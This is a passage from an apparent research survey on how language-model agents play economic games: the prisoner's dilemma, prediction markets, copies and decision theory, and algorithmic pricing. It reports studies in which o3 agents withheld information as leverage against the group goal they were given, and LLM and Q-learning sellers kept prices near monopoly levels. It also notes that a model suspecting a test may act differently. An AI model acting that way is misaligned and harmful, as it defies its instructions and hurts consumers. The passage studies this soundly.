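| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People cooperate in about 10 to 20 percent of last rounds, so the newer Claude models are further from equilibrium than people, whether because they value fairness or because they don't take into account that defection in the last round can't be punished. The table shows no clear trend towards equilibrium as capability increases. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the large models, defected as suddenly as Gemini 3 Pro, and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round far more often than Sonnet 4.5.

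GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the backward-induction prediction, which is to defect in every round, but playing that way can earn fewer points. Against tit-for-tat, with the standard payoffs, defecting in all ten rounds earns 14 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Cooperating throughout earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32, the highest possible score, and Gemini 3 Pro did roughly that. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that cooperating until near the end can even be an equilibrium if players think their partner might be playing tit-for-tat. An agent that is good at earning points may therefore look further from the textbook equilibrium than one that always defects.

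### Whether capability makes models selfish

Affonso tested some models both with and without extended reasoning, which gives a cleaner comparison than testing different generations. Reasoning raised the strategic depth scores of both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperation fell only slightly, from 39.8 to 39.3 percent for Haiku and from 28.5 to 26.5 percent for Gemini. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its standard model, V3. Better reasoning therefore did not make models much more selfish in these games, which conflicts with the public goods results that Teo cites.

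The experiment by Yadav and colleagues in which helping was free included too few models to show whether more capable models cooperate more or less. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and group performance was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the relationship could be strongly negative or strongly positive. o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini, reaching 17 percent of the best possible group result compared with 50 percent, but one pair of models can't establish that stronger models cooperate less.

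The agents' private notes suggest that o3 treated the task as a negotiation. Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's notes, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

o3's withholding isn't a move towards equilibrium, because it would gain a selfish agent nothing, and an agent pursuing the group's revenue, as the prompt instructed, should always have helped. The small bonus for sharing, worth 10 percent of a task for each piece shared, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the best possible result. Spelling out what to do in the prompt instead, with payoffs unchanged, raised output by 83 percent. Since both changes improved o3's output, its poor result doesn't show a fixed preference for its own payoff.

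Newer models can also depart from equilibrium when the prompt tells them to be selfish. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had models play single-round games against copies of themselves. Each prompt told the model to maximise its own reward and said that the other player ran the same model. The researchers scored the combined payoff on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome.

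GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above zero in nearly all the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a positive score means that players cooperated at least some of the time, so a higher score means play further from equilibrium. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. Most of the 11 small open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. These models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their size did not predict their scores.

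The two stronger models did much better than several small ones in games where both players gain by choosing different actions. In those games the best joint outcome is an equilibrium, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it isn't. The stronger models thus often reached good joint outcomes whether or not those were equilibria. The information that the partner was a copy may have helped, so the result may not hold with partners that aren't copies.

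### Working out what others know

Cooperation games are a poor test of whether models can find an equilibrium, because a model that can find it may still choose to cooperate. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) used a prediction market instead. Three agents traded shares that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 otherwise. Each agent had part of the information needed to answer the question and was prompted to maximise its own expected payoff.

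Michael Ostrovsky proved that in every Nash equilibrium of markets like these, trading eventually moves the price to the shares' true value. His theorem assumes unlimited rounds, while these markets had three, six or nine. But three rounds are enough if each trader moves the price to its own current estimate and everyone knows this.

The hardest version has three signals, A, B and C, each equally likely to be yes or no, and each trader sees two of them. The shares pay only if exactly two signals are yes. All three are yes, so the shares are worthless.

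1. Trader 1 sees that B and C are yes. The shares pay only if A is no, so the trader sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been no, the price would have been 0, so everyone learns that at least one of them is yes.
2. Trader 2 sees that A and C are yes and also sets the price at 0.5. If C had been no, Trader 2 would have known that B was yes. It would then have known the answer for certain and set the price at 0 or 1. The unchanged price therefore reveals that C is yes.
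3. Trader 3 sees that A and B are yes, infers that C is too, and sets the price at 0.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight mostly small models in 12 teams. In April, he ran another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the true value.

| Market | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
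| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Capability clearly helped in the easier markets. In the hardest one, the stronger traders in April made fewer disastrous errors, but their markets reached the equilibrium price no more often. Across all 12 January teams, 30.3 percent of these markets ended with a price close to 1 for worthless shares. Only 10.4 percent did so in April, while the proportion that ended near 0.5 rose from 37.6 to 66.0 percent.

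The hardest market is a version of a well-known puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat but their own. The January models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market. Newer models may do better, since the April teams used the leading models of that time.

Galanis also looked for planning in the January models' public comments. Agents revealed their private signals more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market, even when the prompt said that the market would last nine rounds. A trader who revealed its signal in round 6 of a nine-round market still had a trade left in round 9 and might have profited by keeping the signal private. The first two traders revealed their signals only slightly more often, or no more often, at their own last trades. This second result is weaker evidence against backward induction,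 because a trader with no trades left gains nothing by revealing its signal.

### Acting on beliefs

Correct beliefs lead to equilibrium only if agents act on them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the study that inferred models' beliefs from their answers, also shows how consistently models act on those beliefs. For each of 500 cases in three areas, a model answered 16 questions about one uncertain fact, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in Werewolf was the werewolf. The model had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others.

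For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of a model's answers ranked its other answers correctly in about 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, where guessing would score 50 percent. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Asking one of the most capable models for a single probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined.

Stronger models were also less sensitive to framing. The researchers described the same decision in three ways: act if the fact is more than one-third likely, act knowing that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins 2 points if the fact is true and loses 1 if it isn't. An agent that maximises its expected payoff should use the same threshold each time. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest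 models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra.

These were single decisions that nobody could respond to. Even in Werewolf, the model only judged records of games that others had played. A model's beliefs can also change as it reasons. In Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to start with. Two copies of one model may therefore enter the same game with different beliefs.

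Acting consistently on a wrong belief can take an agent further from equilibrium. The six models Foster tested, including the recent Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost always chose the big-prize action as Row. That would be the right choice if they expected their opponent to pick each action half the time. A careless Row would sometimes choose the other action, which would bring it closer to equilibrium. Foster's tests rejected the equilibrium rate for every model in both roles at the two larger prizes. Human subjects in an earlier experiment with the same relative payoffs chose the big-prize action 96 percent of the time, so the newest models made the same mistake as people at about the same rate.

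## Which game the agent is actually playing

An equilibrium forecast assumes that the analyst has described the game correctly and that the agents play an equilibrium of it. If the forecast fails, at least one assumption is wrong, but we often can't tell which from the agents' choices. Much of the difficulty is in specifying the payoffs, because an agent may not value the points its prompt offers, or may value other things too.

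Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated in 57 percent of the final rounds that Affonso recorded, although the prompt said that no round would follow. That figure pools ten games, but suppose every choice came from the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player that wants only its own points should never cooperate in the final round of that game. The analyst can conclude that Opus doesn't play equilibria, or can redescribe the game so that cooperation makes sense.

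### Four explanations for one number

Opus might simply make mistakes. Let c be the probability that its partner cooperates. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so its average lead is 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c. Quantal response equilibrium then gives

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 + c))).

The lead is always positive, so this probability can't exceed 50 percent, and no value of lambda gives 57 percent. The probability is 50 percent when lambda is 0, 46 percent when lambda is 0.1 and 23 percent when lambda is 1.

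Opus might instead value its partner's points. By the earlier calculation, an agent that values each of its partner's points as much as w of its own prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if w is above 2/3, and with a defector if w is above 1/4. If the partner cooperates with probability c, w must be above (1 + c)/(4 − c), which is about 0.46 when c is 0.57.

Alternatively, Opus may treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Suppose it assigns probability m to the two choices matching. Cooperating then earns 3m on average. Defecting earns 1 if the choices match and 5 if they don't, an average of 5 − 4m. Cooperating is better when 3m > 5 − 4m, or m > 5/7 (about 71 percent).

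Finally, Opus might doubt that the round is the last. Suppose it believes that after each round another will follow with probability d, and that its partner answers any defection with permanent defection. Cooperation then makes sense if d is at least 1/2, as in the open-ended game described earlier. The threshold is the same if Opus expects at most one extra round and plans to defect in it, because its expected payoff is 3 + 5d if it cooperates now and 5 + d if it defects.

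Each explanation predicts something different in another experiment:

| Explanation | When it allows cooperation | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Never more than half the time | Collect many more last rounds and check whether the rate stays above 50% |
| Concern for the partner | w above 2/3 or 1/4, depending on the partner | Replace the partner with a passive recipient, and offer 5 and 0 or 3 each |
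| Own choice as evidence | m above 5/7 | Play one round against a copy, then one against a coin toss |
| Doubt about the ending | d of at least 1/2 | Compare a fixed ending with a random one |

The passive recipient makes no choice, so correlation and future punishment can't matter. An agent that still picks 3 points each over 5 for itself and none for the recipient must value the recipient's points or fairness itself. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) used a design that suits the last row, with language models playing prisoner's dilemmas whose ending was either fixed or dependent on dice.

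Affonso's data count against some of these explanations. Across all rounds, Opus nearly always copied its partner's previous move, which is far from random. The 57 percent rate alone can't rule out random play, because with at most 90 matches, a player tossing a coin would reach it roughly one time in ten.

That pattern is also hard to explain by a fixed concern for the partner, if Opus expects partners to repeat their last move. With w above 2/3, it would cooperate with defectors as well as cooperators, and with w between 1/4 and 2/3, it would cooperate only with defectors. The pattern fits better if w depends on what the partner did, and is high for partners that cooperated and low for those that didn't. But a selfish player also has reason to reciprocate before the last round, so the rates for round ten alone would be more informative. Affonso has published the full dataset, so they are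 easy to check.

Doubt about the ending seems a less likely explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round ten of the same games. The Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning, even in the last round. Affonso notes, though, that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

### Fairness or self-interest

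*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) also attributes cooperation to fairness. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro and played two economic games. In one, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. An agent that bids x against a rival's bid of y earns 2x/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

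The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. When told to maximise only their current-round earnings, they converged to the equilibrium. When told to maximise total earnings over many rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their opening moves. They reached the cooperative outcome when they were also told that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised to bid well below the Nash level, match low bids and punish high ones. Because this prompt describes the cooperative strategy, the result is weak evidence that the agents preferred fairness.

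The other game was Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. Each of two agents earned its quantity times (15 − total quantity). In equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25, but if each produces 3.75, both earn about 28.1. The agents started at 5 and had both reached 3.75 by round five. When the researchers made the opponent overproduce in round six, the agent raised its output to 5. It went back to 3.75 after the opponent cut production.

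The agents' written reasoning often appealed to fairness, but their choices at the end of the match suggest self-interest. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and in the final round an agent chose 5.25, the exact best response to 4.5. An agent that valued its rival's earnings for their own sake would have restrained its output in the final round too. This matches the last-round defection that Affonso found in Gemini's Pro models. Stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of an agent's payoffs unless its choices support them.

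In larger groups, cooperation broke down when agents could see only the group's total output, even though their payoffs depended only on that total and their own output. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness, but agents that were confused by the task might behave the same way.

### Stakes, languages and stories

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't change play if the stated payoffs are all that an agent cares about. If play does change, the pattern may show what the analyst left out. Suppose an agent has a fixed dislike of betraying its partner. This dislike outweighs the gain from defecting only when the stakes are small, so cooperation should fall as the stakes rise. Quantal response with a fixed lambda also predicts that cooperation will fall, from about half the time towards zero.

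In the payoff-scaling experiment described earlier, Han and colleagues found the opposite in two of the five models, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano, which cooperated more at ordinary scales than at the smallest ones. The models often responded to scale in opposite directions, so averaging across models hid much of the effect. Neither a fixed moral cost nor ordinary noise can explain the whole pattern.

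The scale of the payoffs could even reverse the effect of instructions. When some payoffs were above 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 21 percentage points more if told to be cooperative than if told to be selfish, but it cooperated 22 points less when no payoff was above 1. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference went from 22 points more cooperation to 46 points less. Within every model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others.

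Han and colleagues suggest several causes, including a crime story that stays the same as the payoffs shrink, the unusual way models represent fractions, and differences in training, but their experiment can't separate them. The largest changes came at low payoff scales, though, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found no qualitative change when it multiplied the payoffs of a one-round prisoner's dilemma by 3 or 10. Both results would fit if models have difficulty with small numbers, in which case they would be misreading the game rather than showing a preference about its outcomes.

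The story around a game also affects how models play. In 2023 Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 four two-player games set in contexts such as diplomacy, business and friendship. GPT-3.5's choices depended mostly on the context, while GPT-4's depended more on the structure of the game. For *FAIRGAME* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues built software to vary the language, the assigned personality and whether agents are told the number of rounds, and found that outcomes depended on such details. Stronger models are still sensitive to the story. In the more recent experiment by Cobben and colleagues described earlier, models chose the equilibrium action far more often when given a bare payoff table than when given a story.

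The story that accompanies a payoff table can give an agent good reason to treat the game differently. An agent that reads about two allied countries may infer that they will meet again, which would make cooperation sensible even if the table covers only one round. An analyst can test how much game theory still explains by varying the payoffs within each story. If raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator reduces cooperation in every story, the theory can predict changes in cooperation even though it can't predict the starting level. If it reduces cooperation in some stories and increases it in others, the payoffs alone are little help in predicting what the agent will do.

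### Copies and correlated choices

Game theory normally treats the players' decisions as independent. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software can easily break this assumption, because two customers may use copies of the same agent. Whether an agent should cooperate with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma depends on its decision theory. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause its copy's, so defecting still earns more. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent considers what it should expect to happen given each choice. It should expect its copy to choose as it does, so cooperating is better.

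*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested this reasoning in nine models. Each prompt described a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told the model to maximise its points. Some prompts also stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0 to 100 percent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. In this game, an agent with a w above 1/2 would cooperate whatever its partner did, so the result also puts an upper limit on how altruistic these models are under such a prompt.

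Six of the nine models defected fully at zero similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and cooperated fully at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, then stopped cooperating as similarity approached 100 percent. The models' reasoning regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff but rarely mentioned the total for both players, which suggests that they cooperated because they expected to gain from it.

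The threshold depends on what a dissimilar partner would do. The 5/7 figure for the last round assumes that such a partner does the opposite of what the agent does. Models more often assumed that it would defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a probability b that the partner's choice follows the agent's, cooperating then earns 3b and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b exceeds only 1/3.

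The experiment favours this second assumption. In its basic game, the threshold is 50 percent if dissimilar partners defect and 75 percent if they do the opposite of what the agent does, and the models switched to cooperating near these values. When the researchers made each act of cooperation worth 3 points more to the partner, the thresholds fell to 20 and 60 percent. With that increase or a larger one, three models cooperated nearly all the time from similarity levels of 10 to 30 percent.

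Other results suggest that a similarity score can affect an agent's choices even when it isn't evidence of anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly identified such scores as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the agents' differences instead of their similarity. A forecaster therefore needs to know what an agent has been told about its partner as well as how correlated their choices are.

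### Newcomb-like tests

Researchers also ask models directly about problems in which the two decision theories disagree. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the standard example, Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

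Language models generally take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to do so, and that every model tested in June 2025 took one box. In its 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If these attitudes carry over to behaviour, more capable agents could move further from Nash equilibrium when they play against copies of themselves.

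However, it isn't clear that the models follow evidential decision theory. In the *Smoking Lesion* problem, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone using simple evidential reasoning would avoid smoking because it is a sign of the gene, while someone using causal reasoning would have no reason to avoid it. The major models of early 2026 took one box but chose to smoke, so neither theory in its simple form explains both answers. Some test questions also measure other things. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her software will learn to behave causally. Opus answered no, which counts as a causal answer but may only reflect its view of when an assistant should give warnings.

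Training can shift these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1. The training compared 16 answers to the same prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If a share c of the group cooperates, cooperators average about 2c − 1 and defectors about 2c. Defectors always score one point more, so training favours defection, even though everyone would earn more if all 16 cooperated than if all 16 defected.

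Kimi learned to defect, and its stated views changed too. It became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct. It never agreed before training that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 answers. The training games closely resembled the questions, so more varied training might have a weaker effect. But the result shows that being a copy doesn't by itself determine how an agent will treat its copies.

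### Readable code and commitments

Agents that can read each other's source code play yet another game. Conitzer and Oesterheld analyse it as a game between two designers who each submit a program. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Both programs then cooperate, and if either designer submits anything else, the other's program defects, so this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the designers. The equilibrium is fragile because even a trivial difference in the code destroys cooperation.

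A more robust program cooperates with probability 1 percent and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but every level has a 1 percent chance of cooperating without simulating, so the chain eventually ends and both cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program that always defects would average 1.04 against this one, while a program that always cooperates would earn 3. Each designer has made a selfish best response, but an observer who saw only the two moves might conclude that the agents were irrational or kind.

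Commitments change the game by removing options. For example, two sides can disarm in small steps, each verifying the other's last step before taking its own. Software may make such commitments easier, because an agent's owner can add code that rules out certain strategies and let the other side inspect it. An analyst who still includes the removed options in the model will predict the wrong outcome.

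An agent may also be unsure whether it is in a real game or a simulation. Suppose a player can send $10 to an agent, which receives $30 and decides how much to return. A selfish agent would return nothing, so the player would send nothing. But the player might first simulate the agent to see what it would do. If the agent is in the simulation, returning $15 leads the player to send the real money, and the real agent gains $15 if it also returns $15. If the agent is already in the real game, returning $15 costs it $15. An agent that expects its real counterpart to return $15 therefore does better by returning the money if it thinks it is more likely to be in the simulation. A language model that suspects a test could cooperate for a similar reason, and its choices would look the same as those of a model that cares about its partner.

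### Payoffs that fit anything

An analyst can describe an agent's situation as so many different games that one of them will nearly always fit its choices. If the analyst assumes the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, for example, every choice is a best response. More plausible payoffs can be just as uninformative if the analyst picks them after seeing the choices, because other payoffs could have been picked to fit any other result.

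Yao and colleagues' analysis of the Cournot game comes close to this. They assume that each agent adds θ times its rival's earnings to its own. If an agent produces x and its rival produces y, its choice is optimal when

θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y.

In round two, one agent produced 4 while the other produced 5, which gives the first a θ of 0.4. By round five, both produced 3.75, which gives a θ of 1. The researchers describe this as growing trust, but the formula gives a value of θ for any output. They also propose a rule for how θ changes, derived from the agents' reasoning and choices in the same experiments. One factor in that rule is the share of rounds remaining, which keeps θ below 1 after the first round, so the rule can't produce the value of 1 inferred for round five.

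The remedy is to estimate payoffs in one set of games and predict choices in another. Suppose the analyst explains Opus's 57 percent by a concern for its partner combined with some random error. Many pairs of w and lambda fit that figure exactly. They disagree about what would happen if the temptation payoff fell from 5 to 4:

| Weight on the partner's points (w) | Lambda that fits 57% | Predicted cooperation with a temptation of 4 |
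|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 58% |

In the new game, cooperating is worth 3w − 1 more to the agent than defecting, whatever the partner does, so we can predict the agent's choice without guessing what it expects the partner to do. Results from the new game would show which pair of values fits best, but they wouldn't test the theory, because two unknowns can always be chosen to fit two observations. The theory could only fail from a third game onwards, and the analyst has to predict that game's result before looking at the data.

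The similarity experiment comes closer to such a test. Its model takes the similarity score from the prompt and the threshold from the payoffs, so it has no parameters to fit. When cooperation became more valuable, the threshold moved in the predicted direction. But the model was built partly to capture this behaviour, so its success still needs to be confirmed in new games.

Estimated payoffs are useful only if they stay the same when the game changes. Han and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for large changes of scale. An analyst could use a different w for each scale, language and story, but would then have to measure each one before predicting anything, and the payoffs would be no more useful than a record of past choices.

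## Whether high prices set by AI agents are an equilibrium or a habit

Researchers have tested predictions about artificial agents most closely in pricing. An agent's payoff is its firm's profit, which the experimenter calculates from a formula, so there is less doubt about the game than in the cases above. The main doubt is about the agents' strategies. Suppose two sellers both charge a high price. Each may avoid undercutting the other because the other would retaliate, in which case the high price can be an equilibrium. Or each may follow a rule that ignores the other, such as charging twice its costs. Either seller could then earn more by charging less, so the high price is only a habit.

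### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use the same market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and both set their prices at the same time in every period. Each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1's share of the customers is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

and its profit per potential customer is that share times (p₁ − 1). For 100 potential customers, the profits are roughly:

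| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (Nash) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The second is what one owner of both firms would choose. Two separate firms can't sustain it in a single period, because each would gain by cutting its price.

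A threat can remove that temptation. Suppose each firm values next period's profit at d times this period's, and both return to the Nash price for good after any cut. Keeping the high price is at least as good as cutting if

33.8/(1 − d) ≥ 41.2 + 22.3d/(1 − d),

which holds when d is at least about 0.39. By the folk theorem, patient firms can sustain many other prices in the same way, so the theory allows high prices here without predicting them.

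Economists using the strict definition say firms collude only when they keep prices high by punishing any firm that undercuts. High prices alone don't show that firms are doing this. The usual measure of how high prices are is the profit gain, which is 0 if firms earn the Nash profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit.

### Q-learning programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked for punishment in programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each action in each situation. Here the action was one of 15 prices and the situation was the pair of prices from the period before, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

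new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + d × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much each new result changes a program's estimates. Each program picked prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. The programs had no information about demand and couldn't send messages.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, with d at 0.95. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. At a middle setting, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the settings.

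They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the other program cut its own price in response by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent. When the forced cut was small, both programs then cut further, which is hard to explain as a mechanical drift back to the old price.

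Programs that couldn't collude provide a comparison. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish, and their profits were only slightly above Nash. When d was 0.35, too low for the threat above to work, the profit gain was 16 percent, and the coarse price grid could account for up to 12 of those 16 points.

Equilibrium describes these programs well, but only in the situations that arose during play. In about half of the sessions in the main experiment, each program's play was a best response to the other's final strategy, and on average the programs fell only 0.2 percent short of the best achievable profit. Very few pairs played best responses in all 225 situations. The profit gain also fell as firms were added, from 85 percent with two to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

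Other learning programs often price competitively. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning rules in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without a rule called UCB had prices close to the Nash price, which is near cost in that market. Five of the seven pairings with UCB did too, but two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum.

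### Language models as sellers

A shop can't wait 850,000 periods for its software to learn, which was a good reason to doubt that Q-learning would cause collusion in practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market, and these agents needed no training on it. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers prompted it to seek the highest long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

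Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. In one, they told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Agents set prices above the Nash equilibrium level with both prompts. Profits were close to the monopoly level with the first prompt, while prices averaged 1.69 with the second. In February 2026 they tested the first prompt again with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average and earned a profit gain of about 43 percent.

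To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, and had it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while plans to undercut lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, but an agent's plan to avoid a price war doesn't show that its rival would start one.

Fish and colleagues also measured how an agent's price varied with its rival's previous price. When the rival had charged 0.10 less, the agent charged about 0.010 less under the first prompt and 0.002 less under the second. They describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. The punishment is very mild compared with the Q-learners', though.

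If the prospect of future losses keeps prices up, agents that give less weight to future profit should charge less. Fish and colleagues added a statement to the second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The instruction didn't state how much to discount later profit, so an agent could have followed it and still valued later profit enough to collude.

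### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it, and when, from sudden breaks in each station's pricing behaviour. Most of these breaks fell around the time the software spread.

Comparing a station before and after it adopts software could mislead, because the station might have adopted it in response to changes in its local market. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by its brand's headquarters to predict adoption by the station, because the brand's decision is less likely to depend on conditions around any one station.

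Adopting the software raised margins only at stations that had competitors. Where two stations competed, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both had adopted it. Software that simply added a larger markup would probably have raised margins at isolated stations too, and at stations whose one rival hadn't adopted it. This suggests that the programs' effect on each other matters, and Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, wrote that the software may have softened competition. But the data can't show what a program would have done if its rival had undercut it, because nobody could force a station to undercut its rival and compare the result with an identical market where it hadn't.

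### Forcing an agent to cheat

Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) is an audit that extends Calvano and colleagues' forced price cuts to language models, whose answers vary at random.

1. The auditor runs a market for a while and then copies it, including the price history, the agents' notes and the random seeds that will determine later answers. Without any interference, the copy should continue much like the original.
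2. In the copy, the auditor forces one agent to cut its price for one period, for example by 10 percent. Its rival remains free to respond.
3. The auditor compares the rival's next price in the two markets. Suppose both agents were charging 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63. A rival that then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original has followed the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1.
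4. The auditor compares this response with that of a firm that only maximises its current profit. Such a firm would follow 0.29 to 0.44 of a cut without intending to punish anyone. The rival is enforcing high prices only if its response is larger than that and the cheater ends up worse off than in the original market.

The audit also needs checks, because it could miss punishment or find it where there is none. Agents that can't collude, such as those that consider only the current period, show what prices look like without any threat. Agents known to punish show that the audit can detect punishment. The Q-learners responded with a price cut 1.3 times the size of the forced cut, and a small model told to punish responded with one 1.72 times the size.

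The last check is to change the currency unit. If every cost and price becomes ten times larger, every equilibrium price does too, but a price set by habit may not. For example, an agent that always adds 0.5 to its cost charges 1.50 when its cost is 1, close to the Nash price of 1.47. After the change, its cost is 10 and it charges 10.50, well below the Nash price of 14.70.

The audit is less precise for models that run on a developer's servers. When no price cut was forced, paired copies of models on the researchers' own machines gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls, while paired copies of OpenAI's models did so in 23 to 45 percent. These mismatches add noise to the measured response but don't bias it.

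### What the training partner teaches

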